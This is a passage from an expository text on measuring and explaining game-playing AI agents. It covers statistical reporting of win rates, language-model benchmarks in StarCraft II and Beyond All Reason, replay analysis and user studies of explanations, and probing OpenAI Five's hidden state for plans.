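They recommend reporting an interval, computed with the *bootstrap*, instead of a single average. A computer draws five runs at random from the five in the example, allowing repeats, and averages their results. It does this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages. When there are several tasks, it draws separately within each task so that every task keeps its weight. With only five runs, the interval is itself rough because resampling cannot include kinds of failure that never occurred in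 those runs.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose summarizing results with the *interquartile mean*, which is the average of the scores pooled from all runs and tasks after dropping the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. An ordinary mean can depend heavily on one task with an enormous score. A median across tasks can be unaffected by failures. If a method scores 0, 0, 80, 85 and 90 on five tasks, its median is 80, and it would still be 80 if both zeros were 80s.

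The interquartile mean can hide failures too, because it drops the worst quarter of the results, which may be the most interesting ones for a game agent. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend also plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which makes the failures visible.

None of these methods can produce an interval that covers variation between full training runs of AlphaStar or OpenAI Five. Neither developer repeated the full training under the same procedure, so the size of that variation is unknown.

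### A proposed standard for reports

Reports on game-playing agents often leave out details that readers need to compare agents. Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, propose a standard list of what to include. The table summarises it, with examples from StarCraft II.

| Part of the report | What to describe | Examples |
|---|---|---|
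| The problem | The task, how the game measures success, what the agent observes, how it acts, and any limits on it | Full game or small battle; camera or whole map; limit on actions |
| The solution | Hardware, computation for training and for play, size of the model, and human knowledge built into it | AlphaStar's 971,000 human games; TStarBot-X's six handwritten rules |
| The measurement | Opponents, number and variety of games, how the scores are combined, and statistical significance | Level of the built-in opponent; number of maps |

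Their distinction between repeating a battle and changing it explains what went wrong with SMAC. Repeating the same battle makes the result less dependent on luck, but testing whether an agent can handle a new situation requires different maps, levels or armies. SMAC repeated the same battles many times without varying them enough, and SMACv2 added new situations.

Volz and Naujoks also ask for baselines, including a random agent and some human players, so that readers know what a score means. They prefer a win rate against fixed opponents to a tournament rating, because the rating depends on who else took part. This advice has a drawback in StarCraft II, where strong agents win every game against a fixed built-in opponent and may do so with a memorised routine. Tournament ratings avoid that limit but have Elo's problems with cycles and near-copies. Reporting both would cover more of the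 weaknesses than choosing one.

They do not want journals to accept or reject papers on benchmark scores alone, which would reward small adjustments that raise the score. They had not yet tried their guidelines on real experiments when they proposed them. Even a complete report only shows how two tests differ. If one agent played with a camera on four maps and another saw all of a single map, readers will know that the two win rates are not comparable, but not which agent is better.

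### Language models in StarCraft II

Language models can play strategy games without being trained on them. A program, often called a *harness*, describes the situation in words, prompts the model for an action, and turns the response into game commands. The score therefore measures the combined performance of the model and the harness.

Shen and colleagues built SC2Arena to test such agents in complete games with all three races, where the model has to give orders to individual units. Their harness, StarEvolve, prompts the model first for a plan and then for exact commands, checks the answers, and sends faulty ones back. The table shows the results of removing parts of StarEvolve. Every version used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and played 60 games against level 7.

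| Harness | Games won | Commands that the game could carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and checking | 55% | 48% |
| Checking only | 40% | 51% |
| Planning only | 37% | 19% |
| Neither | 2% | 21% |

The same model won either one game in 60 or more than half its games, depending on the program around it. Without the checks, about four in five of its commands were invalid, for example because they named a unit that did not exist or cost more than the player had. A model with sensible plans can therefore score low because it has trouble with the command format. Further training on selected games raised the share of valid commands to 85% and the win rate to 73%.

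Smaller samples from the same project show how much chance can affect win rates. In 20 Protoss games against Zerg at each level, the agent without the extra training won 70% against level 6 and 85% against the stronger level 7. It is unlikely to be truly better against the stronger opponent, and a difference of three games in 20 could easily be due to chance. Shen and colleagues also rank their agents by Elo, but they report five games for each pairing and race in the text and 20 in the chart's caption, so it is unclear how reliable the ratings are.

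*ORAK* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 12 video games, including StarCraft II. In StarCraft II, the model plays Protoss on one map against a Zerg opponent at the "Hard" level. At each step it picks five commands from a list of 72, such as training a unit or launching an attack, and the game pauses while it chooses. Pausing makes the test fairer to slow models, but it removes the time pressure of real-time play. A model that needs a minute for each decision may do well on this test but fail in a normal match.

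Each model played four games. For each result, the table adds the exact 95% interval for the true win rate.

| Player | Games won | Compatible win rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 4 | 40–100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 4 | 19–99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 | 2 of 4 | 7–93% |
| GPT-5, o3-mini | 1 of 4 | 1–81% |
| All eight open models from Llama, Qwen and Minitron | 0 of 4 | 0–60% |
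| Human novices | 1 of 3 | 1–91% |

The data do not establish that GPT-4o is a better player than its successor GPT-5, and it would be odd if it were. If the two were equally good and together won five of their eight games, a split at least as uneven as 4–1 would occur about one time in seven. The gap between four wins and none is harder to explain by chance, since equally good players would produce it only about 3% of the time.

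The design also favours GPT-4o, because Park and colleagues chose the best of several prompting methods for GPT-4o in each game and then used it for every model. From their tests of these methods, they conclude that asking a model to reflect on its past actions without asking it to plan may make it perform worse. In StarCraft II, the evidence is that GPT-4o won none of four games with reflection and two of four without it.

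Park and colleagues also had seven of the models play each other once. Minitron-8B, a small model that had lost all its games against the built-in opponent, beat GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. Park and colleagues suggest that an intelligent opponent may change how the game unfolds, but acknowledge that playing only one game per pair may have distorted the ranking. Repeating each of those three pairings 20 times would show which explanation is right.

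### People and models behind the same interface

*RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tests models that can process images as well as text in Beyond All Reason, an open-source strategy game with larger armies and maps than StarCraft II. The model receives an overview map, up to four close-up views and a written summary. In full games, it gives orders once per minute of game time. The game handles much of the detail, such as finding paths and choosing targets, and pauses while the model generates its orders.

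People use the same interface as the agents and receive the same observations. In terms of the fairness dimensions that Canaan and colleagues distinguish, this equalises input and output, so neither side can win by acting faster or seeing more. The interface may put people at a disadvantage, because they are used to watching the battle and intervening at any moment.

Each model played 30 games in every setting, and people played ten. The table gives win rates against the easy, normal and hard built-in opponents for the strongest model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and for people.

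| Type of match | Gemini 3.7 Flash: easy, normal, hard | People: easy, normal, hard |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | 100%, 43%, 30% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Two against two | 83%, 40%, 20% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Three against four | 17%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 80% |
| Four players, each alone | 20%, 7%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 70% |

Equally good players would each win 50% of their games in a duel but only 25% in a four-player game, so the 20% win rate in the last row is not as low as it would be in a duel. It is still surprisingly low for a model that won every duel against the same easy opponent. Kim and colleagues attribute such results to difficulty playing against several opponents at once.

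The human figures are less precise than they look. People won seven of ten games in the hardest four-player setting. To find the lowest win rate that is compatible with this, we look for the probability *p* at which seven or more wins in ten games would happen only 2.5% of the time:

P(7 or more wins | *p*) = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 35%.

The highest compatible win rate is about 93%, the rate at which people would win seven or fewer of the ten games only 2.5% of the time. Their true win rate in such games could therefore be anywhere from about a third to about 93%. As with the exhibition matches, this range assumes that the games are independent and the players' skill does not vary. Kim and colleagues omit intervals for people because they consider intervals from ten games too wide to be informative.

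Some comparisons hold despite the wide interval. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost all 30 of its games in that setting, so its true win rate is probably below 12%, well under the lowest plausible rate for people. The difference between people and models is less certain in one of the benchmark's five *mini-games*, short tasks that each emphasise a particular skill. In the hardest version of this mini-game, an attack on a fortified base, people won 7 of 10 attempts and the best model, GLM 5.3 Flash, won 12 of 30. If people and the model were equally good, people would come out at least this far ahead by chance about one time in ten.

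Five experienced players rated which skills each mini-game required, without knowing which skill it was meant to test. Every mini-game received its highest average rating for the intended skill. But the players also thought the base attack, which was meant to test whether a model can work out the enemy's defences, required considerable resource management, positioning and planning. A model that fails it may therefore lack any one of these skills. Volz and Naujoks had warned of this difficulty, since a player can cope with hidden information by remembering what it saw, by choosing a plan that works in many cases, or by reacting quickly when something appears.

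The harness mattered here as much as in SC2Arena. Gemini 3.7 Flash won every easy duel with Kim and colleagues' own harness, but only 17%, 43% and 80% with three earlier harnesses they had adapted from StarCraft II. The new harness won 14 of 20 direct games against the best of these. Kim and colleagues point out that the 90% interval for its win rate lies above one half, but the more common 95% interval extends slightly below. The new harness is probably stronger, though the direct games alone leave some doubt.

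### Old models in recent papers

Newer language models can come out before a paper testing older ones is published. Wu and Hu's 2026 paper, which first appeared at a workshop in 2025, has a title about language models in general, but it tests GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all several generations old. Its experiments can show whether a memory of past games helped those models, but not how well current models plan. For its main comparison, the paper takes the rival method's scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the method, so differences in maps or game versions may have affected the result.

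Kim and colleagues tested much newer models, but several, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, are fast, inexpensive versions, and the two GPT models predate GPT-6 Astra. Huang and Xiao found that GPT-6 Astra can write StarCraft II controllers that beat even the strongest cheating built-in opponent. Writing a program in advance is a different task from making decisions during a game, so this result does not show how GPT-6 Astra would do in Beyond All Reason. However, it makes it unsafe to assume that the low scores of earlier or smaller models still apply.

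## Explaining an agent from its play

Researchers study recorded games to find out how an agent plays, not just how often it wins. A StarCraft II recording, called a *replay*, contains every command, and a viewer can pause it, rewind it and look at the map from either player's side. It does not contain the reasons for the commands, so researchers have to infer them, and several reasons often fit the same commands.

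### Descriptions of style as hypotheses

Berner and colleagues describe several habits of OpenAI Five besides its early reliance on large group fights. Human teams usually give each hero an area of the map and reassign it only occasionally, but OpenAI Five moved its heroes back and forth much more often. It also used items and abilities with long recharge times more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity.

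It is fairly easy to check whether such a habit exists by counting. For example, researchers could compare how often heroes change areas in the agent's games and in professional games with the same heroes. The heroes have to match because OpenAI Five played only 17 of them, and some travel more than others regardless of who controls them.

The reason for a habit is harder to establish. OpenAI Five may have used its abilities early because waiting as long as people do is a mistake, or because its training discounted later rewards. Researchers could train copies with different discounts and measure how long each waits to use an ability that is ready. If the copies trained with less discounting wait longer, the discount is at least part of the explanation. The frequent moves across the map may have helped because all five heroes received nearly the same information at once. Researchers could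 test this by delaying the information each hero's network receives about the rest of the team.

AlphaStar's choice of units raises similar questions. DeepMind reports that its agents at first favoured risky early attacks, then dropped them and built more workers. The mix of units also kept changing in the later league. The agents may have been discovering better strategies, or just adapting to whichever opponents the league gave them. One test would be to restrict a late agent to the units that earlier agents preferred. If it won nearly as often, its improvement must have come mainly from something other than its choice of units. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because the agent would have had little recent practice with those units.

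### Summarizing strategies automatically

Nobody can watch thousands of games closely, so Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) developed a program that looks for recurring strategies (*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*). They tested it on a small StarCraft II battle in which the agent has 250 time steps to destroy an enemy command centre. Obstacles may block the way. The agent can capture one of two side buildings to gain reinforcements, the best of which are aircraft that the enemy cannot shoot down.

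The method has five steps:

1. The agent plays 1,000 games with randomly varied starting conditions.
2. A program describes each time step with 51 features, such as whether the agent has aircraft or whether its ground units are advancing on the command centre.
3. It turns each game into a list of numbers that records which conditions held and which actions tended to follow which. It then puts similar games into groups.
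4. For each group, it fills in two templates: "when condition C holds, the agent does A for some time" and "the agent does A until G becomes true".
5. It ranks the resulting statements by how much better they fit the agent than a player that acts at random.

For the ranking, let *p* be the share of the agent's games in which a statement is true, and *q* the share of the random player's games. If *p* is at least as large as *q*, the score is

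*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

A statement that is true in 90% of the agent's games scores 1.76 if it is true in 10% of the random player's games. It scores only 0.04 if it is true in 80% of the random player's games, because it then describes something that happens in this battle almost regardless of who plays.

Sequeira and colleagues first applied the method to a handwritten program whose rules they knew. The method found four groups of games, and the statements matched the rules well. In one group, for example, the program always sent its aircraft to attack the command centre and left its ground units in place.

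They then applied it to an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which destroyed the command centre in 13% of its games, compared with 52% for the handwritten program and 4% for random play. In one group of 158 games, the agent captured the building that provides aircraft and then attacked with the aircraft. In the largest group, 535 games, it usually tried to capture a side building and then wandered around the middle of the map.

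The successful check on the handwritten program is encouraging, but it was easier than explaining an unknown agent because Sequeira and colleagues had chosen the features partly with that program's rules in mind.

The method also calls G the agent's goal, although the template requires only that G became true after the agent did A. An agent that always attacked the nearest building would sometimes gain aircraft too, and the same statement would fit it. Placing the aircraft building farther away than the other would help distinguish the two explanations, because only an agent that values the aircraft has a reason to make the longer trip.

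Sequeira and colleagues attribute the agent's wandering to indecision because their method found no purpose for it. But the method could detect only purposes that fit its 51 features and two templates, so it may have missed one.

### Picking out moments worth watching

Another approach selects a few moments for a person to examine. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate five measures of "interestingness" at every step. The measures require the agent's value function and action probabilities, which a replay alone does not provide, but they do not require the network's internal state.

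| Measure | What it is based on | What a high value is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The predicted future reward | The agent expects to do well |
| Goal conduciveness | How fast that prediction is rising | The situation is improving |
| Incongruity | The reward plus the new prediction, minus the previous prediction | Things went better than predicted |
| Confidence | How concentrated the action probabilities are | The agent strongly prefers a few actions |
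| Riskiness | The gap between the two most probable actions | Choosing the right action matters a lot |

Confidence is 1 − 2*J*, where

*J* = −(1/ln *n*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

for *n* possible actions with probabilities *p*ᵢ. It is 1 if the agent always chooses the same action and −1 if all actions are equally likely. With two actions at 90% and 10%, it is only 0.06.

Riskiness is 2(*p*₁ − *p*₂) − 1, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two highest probabilities. It is a poor measure of the stakes, because an agent can strongly prefer one action even when the others would do just as well. The researchers would have preferred to compare the predicted rewards of the best and worst actions, but their agent did not estimate rewards for individual actions. They found that riskiness adds little information beyond confidence. They sorted 1,000 games into seven groups, and in every group the averages of the two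 measures differ by at most 0.13.

The games came from a battle much like the one in the strategy study, and the agent destroyed the command centre in 36% of them. Although the sorting used only the five measures, the groups corresponded to different courses of play. In some groups, the agent gained aircraft and used them to win, while in others it gained siege tanks, which are armoured ground units, and then wandered around. Its confidence was high when it commanded aircraft and low when it commanded tanks. An operator could use this to decide which situations the agent should practise.

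The analysis also flagged single moments, such as a sudden drop in confidence in the use of aircraft around step 85 of one game. The replay showed that the aircraft had turned away from the command centre while the ground units began to fight enemy soldiers. Sequeira and colleagues explain the drop with a second model, which predicts confidence from hundreds of facts about the game, and conclude that the aircraft had to help the ground units. The second model can show which facts usually accompany low confidence, but not that the soldiers caused it here. Removing the soldiers from the same position and recalculating the agent's confidence would test whether they did.

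An agent can also be wrong when its confidence is high. For example, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed close to 100% until just before the ring attack succeeded.

In an earlier user study, Sequeira and Gervasio showed people short clips of an agent, selected using different measures. Clips selected using some measures conveyed the agent's abilities and limits better than others, and a variety of clips helped people understand both. The StarCraft II analysis did not include a user study, so it is unclear how much the measures would help people understand agents in that game.

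### What people notice in a game

In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) studied professional StarCraft II commentators to learn what a good explanation of play contains. They collected 1,024 explanations by 16 commentators from ten tournament games between human players, and classified each by the question it answered.

Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, studied how an audience tries to understand an agent. They asked 20 students who played StarCraft to work in pairs and make sense of a 16-minute replay. They told the students that one player was an AI with some flaws, but both were human professionals. The table compares the commentators' explanations with the questions the students asked each other. One explanation could answer several questions.

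| Question | Commentators' explanations | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | 595 (58%) | 148 (73%) |
| What could happen? | 376 (37%) | 16 (8%) |
| How should one play? | 233 (23%) | 9 (4%) |
| Was that a good move? | 112 (11%) | 8 (4%) |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 (3%) | 14 (7%) |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 (under 1%) | 7 (3%) |

Both groups focused much more on what was happening than on why. Two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, so the students' percentages are less representative than they look, but the commentators were consistent with one another.

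People may still be interested in reasons. Commentators have to keep up with the game, which makes it hard to explain a decision by connecting it with something that happened earlier. Dodge and colleagues note that commentators often hint at a reason by describing the situation and then what may follow from it. The students also had trouble keeping up, even though they could pause and rewind. About half of their "why" questions were about something unexpected, so people may ask for reasons more often when an agent plays strangely.

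The students also missed events they considered important. Eight of the ten pairs listed building new bases among the decisive moments, but only one pair noticed all eight new bases in the game. Penney and colleagues examined nine of these omissions and found that fights or possible fights had distracted the students in eight. The students also rarely noted scouting once the fighting had begun, although scouting continued throughout the game.

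Descriptions of an agent's style may therefore overemphasize its fights. AlphaStar's control of units in combat was so striking that viewers could easily have overlooked how it managed its economy or gathered information.

Commentators normally see the whole map, but they switched to one player's view 36 times in the ten games, mostly to check what that player had learned from scouting. Anyone judging an agent's decision needs to check the agent's view too, because a move that looks foolish with the whole map visible may be sensible given what the agent could see.

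### Whether explanations help people understand an agent

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran a controlled experiment with 124 people who had no training in AI. The researchers built a simplified strategy game in which an agent must attack one of four objects each turn. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target and then saw what it did. One group received no explanation of the decisions. The others received a *saliency map* (which highlights the parts of the game that most affected the agent's predictions), a set of *reward bars*, or both.

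Reward bars split the agent's predicted score into its sources. Suppose the agent expects to gain 100 points for destroying an enemy fort and lose 30 for damage to a friendly one, for a total of 70. If it expects 50 points and no losses from attacking a tank, the bars show why it prefers to attack the fort despite the damage.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions. Only people who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than people who saw neither. When the researchers combined the groups, participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than those who did not (*p* = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence (*p* = 0.086).

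The explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent's next move. No group improved over the 14 decisions. On three of those decisions, people without explanations predicted best and people with both kinds of explanation did worst, apparently because they tried to consider too much information. When the agent made a surprising choice between similar enemies, none of the four groups did better than guessing. So a person may describe an agent's general aims well and still be unable to predict what it will do next.

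The reward bars showed that the agent predicted it would lose many points by attacking its own side, although it never did so when it had another choice. Nobody could have learned of this prediction from the agent's moves. During training, the agent had sometimes acted at random to try out new moves, and some of these hit friendly units. The random moves stopped after training, but the agent's predictions still allowed for them. Only eight participants noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen the bars.

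*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that saliency maps helped people predict a Pac-Man agent's moves no more than plain screenshots did. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) warns that explanations based on such maps often cannot be disproved.

Giving people an agent with a known fault is a good test of their understanding, because the researchers know the right answer. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) asked non-experts which of two game-playing agents was malfunctioning, before and after they saw an explanation. *ASQ-IT* (2023) let people search for particular behaviour in a driving task, where one faulty agent tried to hit other cars. That study had 13 participants, eight with the search tool and five with a fixed set of clips, so it could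 detect only a very large difference between the two methods.

A structured procedure may help more than an additional display. The US Army developed the *after-action review*, in which a team discusses an exercise step by step. *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) adapts it for AI. A facilitator first explains the game and the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen, and the person assessing the agent then writes down what happened, why, and what can be learned from it. At the end, the assessor draws conclusions from all the decisions together.

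*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested the procedure on an agent for a simplified StarCraft II game. The game lasts up to 40 rounds, in which each player buys buildings that produce troops or increase income. The troops then march and fight on their own. All participants could see the game and a full explanation of the agent's reasoning, but only some followed the review procedure. On average, those who did were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, and they located faults more precisely. Since both groups had the same information, the procedure probably made the difference.

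This result would be harder to get with AlphaStar or OpenAI Five. The agent in the experiment looked ahead through possible moves, so people could compare its predictions with what happened. In an earlier study by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), participants used such comparisons to show that some of an agent's predictions were false. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five produce no sequence of expected moves to check, and their games contain thousands of decisions instead of 40. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues are developing visual tools to extend the procedure to more complex games (*Why did my AI agent lose?*).

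### Reading intentions into skilful play

People readily explain behaviour by what they believe about the player. The students who thought they were watching an AI were watching a human professional, yet one of them said that the player must have been "programmed to spam" (repeat commands rapidly) and credited its skill at one task to its being a machine. These explanations fit the replay well enough to seem convincing, but they wrongly assumed that the player was an AI.

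In *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2021) later examined how experts explained a real agent. They analysed commentary on AlphaStar's 11 games against TLO and MaNa, including MaNa's own review of his games.

In the fifth game, AlphaStar built a pylon, a cheap support building, inside MaNa's base. The commentator Artosis first called it about as worthless as anything could be. After about eight minutes of analysis, he decided it was a worthwhile sacrifice because it distracted MaNa's units while AlphaStar prepared an attack. MaNa said that during the game he suspected a "master plan", partly because he was already losing 4–0. Looking back, he thought AlphaStar's moves had made no sense and that he should have won.

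The replay alone is not enough to determine which of these accounts is right. With access to the agent, researchers could restart the game many times from just before that moment and block the pylon in half of the runs. If AlphaStar won less often without the pylon, the pylon was useful. This would not prove that AlphaStar had planned the distraction, since training can reinforce a move that happens to work. MaNa's reaction also shows that a player's beliefs about an agent's plans can affect a match, since the player may respond to a threat that does not exist.

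AlphaStar also often attacked up ramps, which people avoid because they cannot see what is waiting at the top. A unit called a sentry can block the ramp and split the attacking army. Attacking up a ramp helped AlphaStar win one game, in which MaNa had made a mistake and had no sentry ready, but in another game a sentry cut off part of its army. AlphaStar may have used what it scouted to tell when an attack was safe, or it may have given the danger too little weight. Researchers could test this by varying whether its scout sees a sentry a few minutes before a possible attack and measuring how often AlphaStar then goes up the ramp.

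The experts also looked for consistent habits, as if AlphaStar were a single player. The commentators thought it best to wall off the entrance to a base with buildings, but AlphaStar seldom did. When it built a wall in MaNa's third game, he complained that he could not see any tendencies. He faced a different agent in each game, so there was no reason to expect the same habits. When another agent built a wall in the follow-up match, a commentator suggested that AlphaStar had taught itself to do so after losing workers to early attacks. It may equally have copied the wall from the human games it had learned from.

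Winning also made AlphaStar's unusual choices look better. Players normally assign 16 workers to the minerals at a base, because extra workers add little income. AlphaStar often used more than 20. This surprised the commentators, but as AlphaStar kept winning, they began to see the extra workers as an advantage. They may have been right, but an agent with much better control of its units can win despite an inefficient economy. Limiting the same agent to 16 workers and measuring its win rate would test whether the extra workers help better than its record against professionals does.

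An agent can be skilled in one part of a game and show poor judgement in another. AlphaStar could manage a battle on several fronts, yet in one game MaNa made it march its whole army back and forth across the map by threatening its base with a single transport ship. Dodge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 20 experienced players rated StarCraft programs after playing against them. The players' ranking differed from the ranking by win rate in matches between the programs, and fighting ability influenced the players' ratings most.

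Language models can give reasons for their moves, but those reasons may not explain how they play. In StarEvolve, for example, the language model writes a plan before it gives orders. Without further training, about half of its commands were invalid, so what happened on the map could differ greatly from the plan. Even when the play matches the plan, the model might have given the same orders without it. Researchers can check this by replacing the plan with a different one and seeing whether the orders change.

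## Reading plans from the network's internal state

Recorded moves alone cannot show whether OpenAI Five plans an attack on a tower or just picks what looks best for the next few seconds. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for the answer inside the network. The natural place to look for plans that last a minute or more is the agent's *hidden state*, the numbers stored in its LSTM.

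### How the hidden-state decoders work

A *hidden-state decoder* is a kind of probe, a small neural network that predicts something about the rest of the game from the agent's hidden state. Most probes are linear, meaning that they only take a weighted sum of the numbers in that state. The decoders for OpenAI Five have several layers, so they can pick up more complicated patterns.

Raiman and colleagues trained decoders to predict whether a hero would soon destroy a particular building or reach a certain part of the map, and whether the enemy would soon destroy one of the team's own buildings. Other decoders predicted future gold, kills and deaths, each hero's wealth compared with its teammates' wealth, and which team would win.

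For an event such as the fall of a tower, the decoder learns to match a label between 0 and 1:

y_t = max(γ·y_{t+1}, x_t).

Here x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number slightly below 1. The label is therefore 1 just before the event and a little smaller at each step further back. If several events lie ahead, only the nearest one affects the label.

Raiman and colleagues set γ to 1 − 1/900. Because the agent observes the game 7.5 times a second, an event 60 seconds away is 450 steps away, and its label is (1 − 1/900)⁴⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The label is 0.78 at 30 seconds and 0.47 at 90 seconds. For rewards, the formula uses a sum instead of a maximum, so two kills count for more than one.

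The training system cut games into 34-second slices and did not wait for a game to finish, so a slice can't show whether a tower will fall in a minute. When the event lies beyond the slice, the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice replaces the missing label, as in training a value function. Suppose a tower will fall in 60 seconds and the slice ends in 20. The ideal prediction at the end of the slice, 40 seconds before the event, is 0.72. Discounting it over the 150 steps from now until then gives 0.61, the same label that the full game would have given. If the decoder instead predicts 0.50 at the end of the slice, the label drops to 0.42. Labels are poor early in training, but they improve as the decoder learns to predict close events and then uses those predictions to learn about more distant ones.

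A decoder's output combines how likely an event is with how soon it will happen. An output of 0.61 could mean that the tower will certainly fall in a minute, or that it has a 61% chance of falling immediately and almost no chance of falling later. Raiman and colleagues set γ to 1 for predicting the winner, so this output is an ordinary estimate of the chance of winning.

### What the decoders predicted

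Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games of self-play. They converted each output into a yes or no using a threshold chosen on 4,000 other games. They measured *recall*, the share of actual events that the decoder predicted, and the *F1 score*, which also accounts for false alarms. For example, if 100 towers fall and a decoder predicts 80 of them but also raises 40 false alarms, its recall is 80% and its F1 score is 73%.

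Raiman and colleagues repeated the test with hidden states from different points in training. The decoders became best at predicting the team's own attacks by version 10,000 of the agent, while their predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until the last version, 56,000. With later versions, the decoders also made their first correct prediction of an event earlier. The researchers conclude that OpenAI Five planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

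That range is less certain than it seems, because lead time is measured only for correct predictions. A decoder that always predicted the fall of every tower would be right very early. The threshold limits this problem, but false alarm rates at 30, 60 and 90 seconds would show more directly how far ahead the decoders are reliable.

The decoders were best at predicting Rerun's attacks at version 10,000, even though the agent later became much stronger. Its rating rose from 210 at version 15,000 to 258 at version 54,000. One possible explanation is that its self-play opponent improved too, so later attacks failed more often and became harder to predict. Another is that the later improvement had little to do with planning attacks.

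Raiman and colleagues also followed the predictions through the two games against OG. In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map. Fifty-five seconds later, when the team was about to destroy them, the predictions included towers inside the enemy base. The team attacked those towers 29 seconds later.

In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. When the team approached it 27 seconds later, the decoders also predicted an attack on a tower on the left side of OG's base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero came to defend that tower, and the decoders stopped predicting that the attack would continue.

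The predictions concern each hero's own part in an attack. In the first game, two heroes attacked a tower, and the predictions that they would destroy it rose. OG's heroes then chased them away, and the predictions fell to zero. Creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later, so the decoders were right that these two heroes would not destroy it themselves.

The win prediction followed the course of the first game against OG. It dropped after about five minutes, when OpenAI Five unexpectedly lost three heroes in quick succession, and reached 95% after about 18 minutes, when the agent had killed three of OG's heroes in a row. When Raiman and colleagues fed the same game to versions of Rerun, the early versions' predictions were less confident, but the later versions' predictions closely matched those of the agent that had played. Since Rerun had made none of the decisions in that game, the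 win prediction seems to depend mostly on the state of the game, and agreement of this kind is not evidence of a plan.

A separate analysis looked at how the network represents actions and items. OpenAI Five turns each of them into a list of learned numbers, called an *embedding*. To compare two embeddings *u* and *v*, Raiman and colleagues used their *cosine similarity*,

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

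which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. They picked pairs of actions that have similar functions in Dota 2. The similarity of these pairs started near 0.03, rose quickly over the first 5,000 versions and levelled off at around 30,000. The average over all pairs stayed near 0.03, so the embeddings had not simply all become more alike.

The agent had thus learned from play that certain actions are related, which may have helped it apply what it learned about one action to another. These similarities between actions are not evidence of planning, because a network can treat two actions alike without preparing to use either.

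### Whether a decodable future is a plan

The decoders also predict the enemy's attacks. OpenAI Five may anticipate these attacks, especially in self-play, where the enemy is a copy of itself, but it doesn't plan them. Successfully predicting a future event is therefore not enough to show that the agent intends to bring it about, even when the event is one of its own attacks.

Much of what happens next in a game can be predicted from the current position. Five healthy heroes walking towards a weakly defended tower will probably attack it. A team also has to destroy the towers along each path to the base in order, so once the outer ones are gone, the next targets are easy to guess. The predicted attacks on towers inside OG's base in the first game may reflect only the position at the time.

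People and separate programs can make such predictions without access to a player's internal state. In *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games*, Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues (2018) trained networks on human games of StarCraft: Brood War to predict hidden and future states of the game from one player's partial observations. When they gave predictions of enemy units to a program with handwritten rules, it won more often against several strong programs.

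OpenAI Five's value function uses the same LSTM as the policy and is trained to predict future rewards, which include points for destroying buildings and penalties for dying. Training therefore favors storing information about coming attacks in the LSTM's hidden state, whether or not the policy uses that information to choose a target.

While the agent trained, the developers let the win predictor's errors adjust the LSTM slightly, but they blocked such adjustments from the other decoders. The information about the winner in the hidden state is therefore less surprising, since training partly put it there. This slight adjustment does not explain how the other decoders could predict attacks on particular towers.

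Two of the decoders' predictions changed what OpenAI Five did, but only because the developers had connected them to handwritten programs. The program that chose heroes before a match used the win predictor, and a script for buying items used each hero's predicted wealth to decide who should buy the items that benefit the whole team. These effects do not show that the policy itself uses the same information.

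The attack that OpenAI Five called off fits two explanations equally well. The agent may have planned to destroy the tower and changed its plan when the defender arrived. Or it may have had no plan, and the decoder lowered its forecast because a defended tower is less likely to fall. The agent's hidden state and behaviour change in both cases.

Two controls could help separate these accounts. Raiman and colleagues compare versions of the agent with one another, but they report no comparison with a decoder that receives only observations. Such a decoder would need the history of observations, since the LSTM also carries information from the past. If it predicted attacks just as well, the accuracy of the original decoders would not be evidence of a plan. If it did worse, the hidden state would contain information that is hard to work out from the observations alone. That information could still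 be a useful summary of the position rather than a plan, because training has already organised the observations for the decoder. Training the same decoder on the hidden state of an untrained network would show how much of the accuracy comes from the decoder's own learning.

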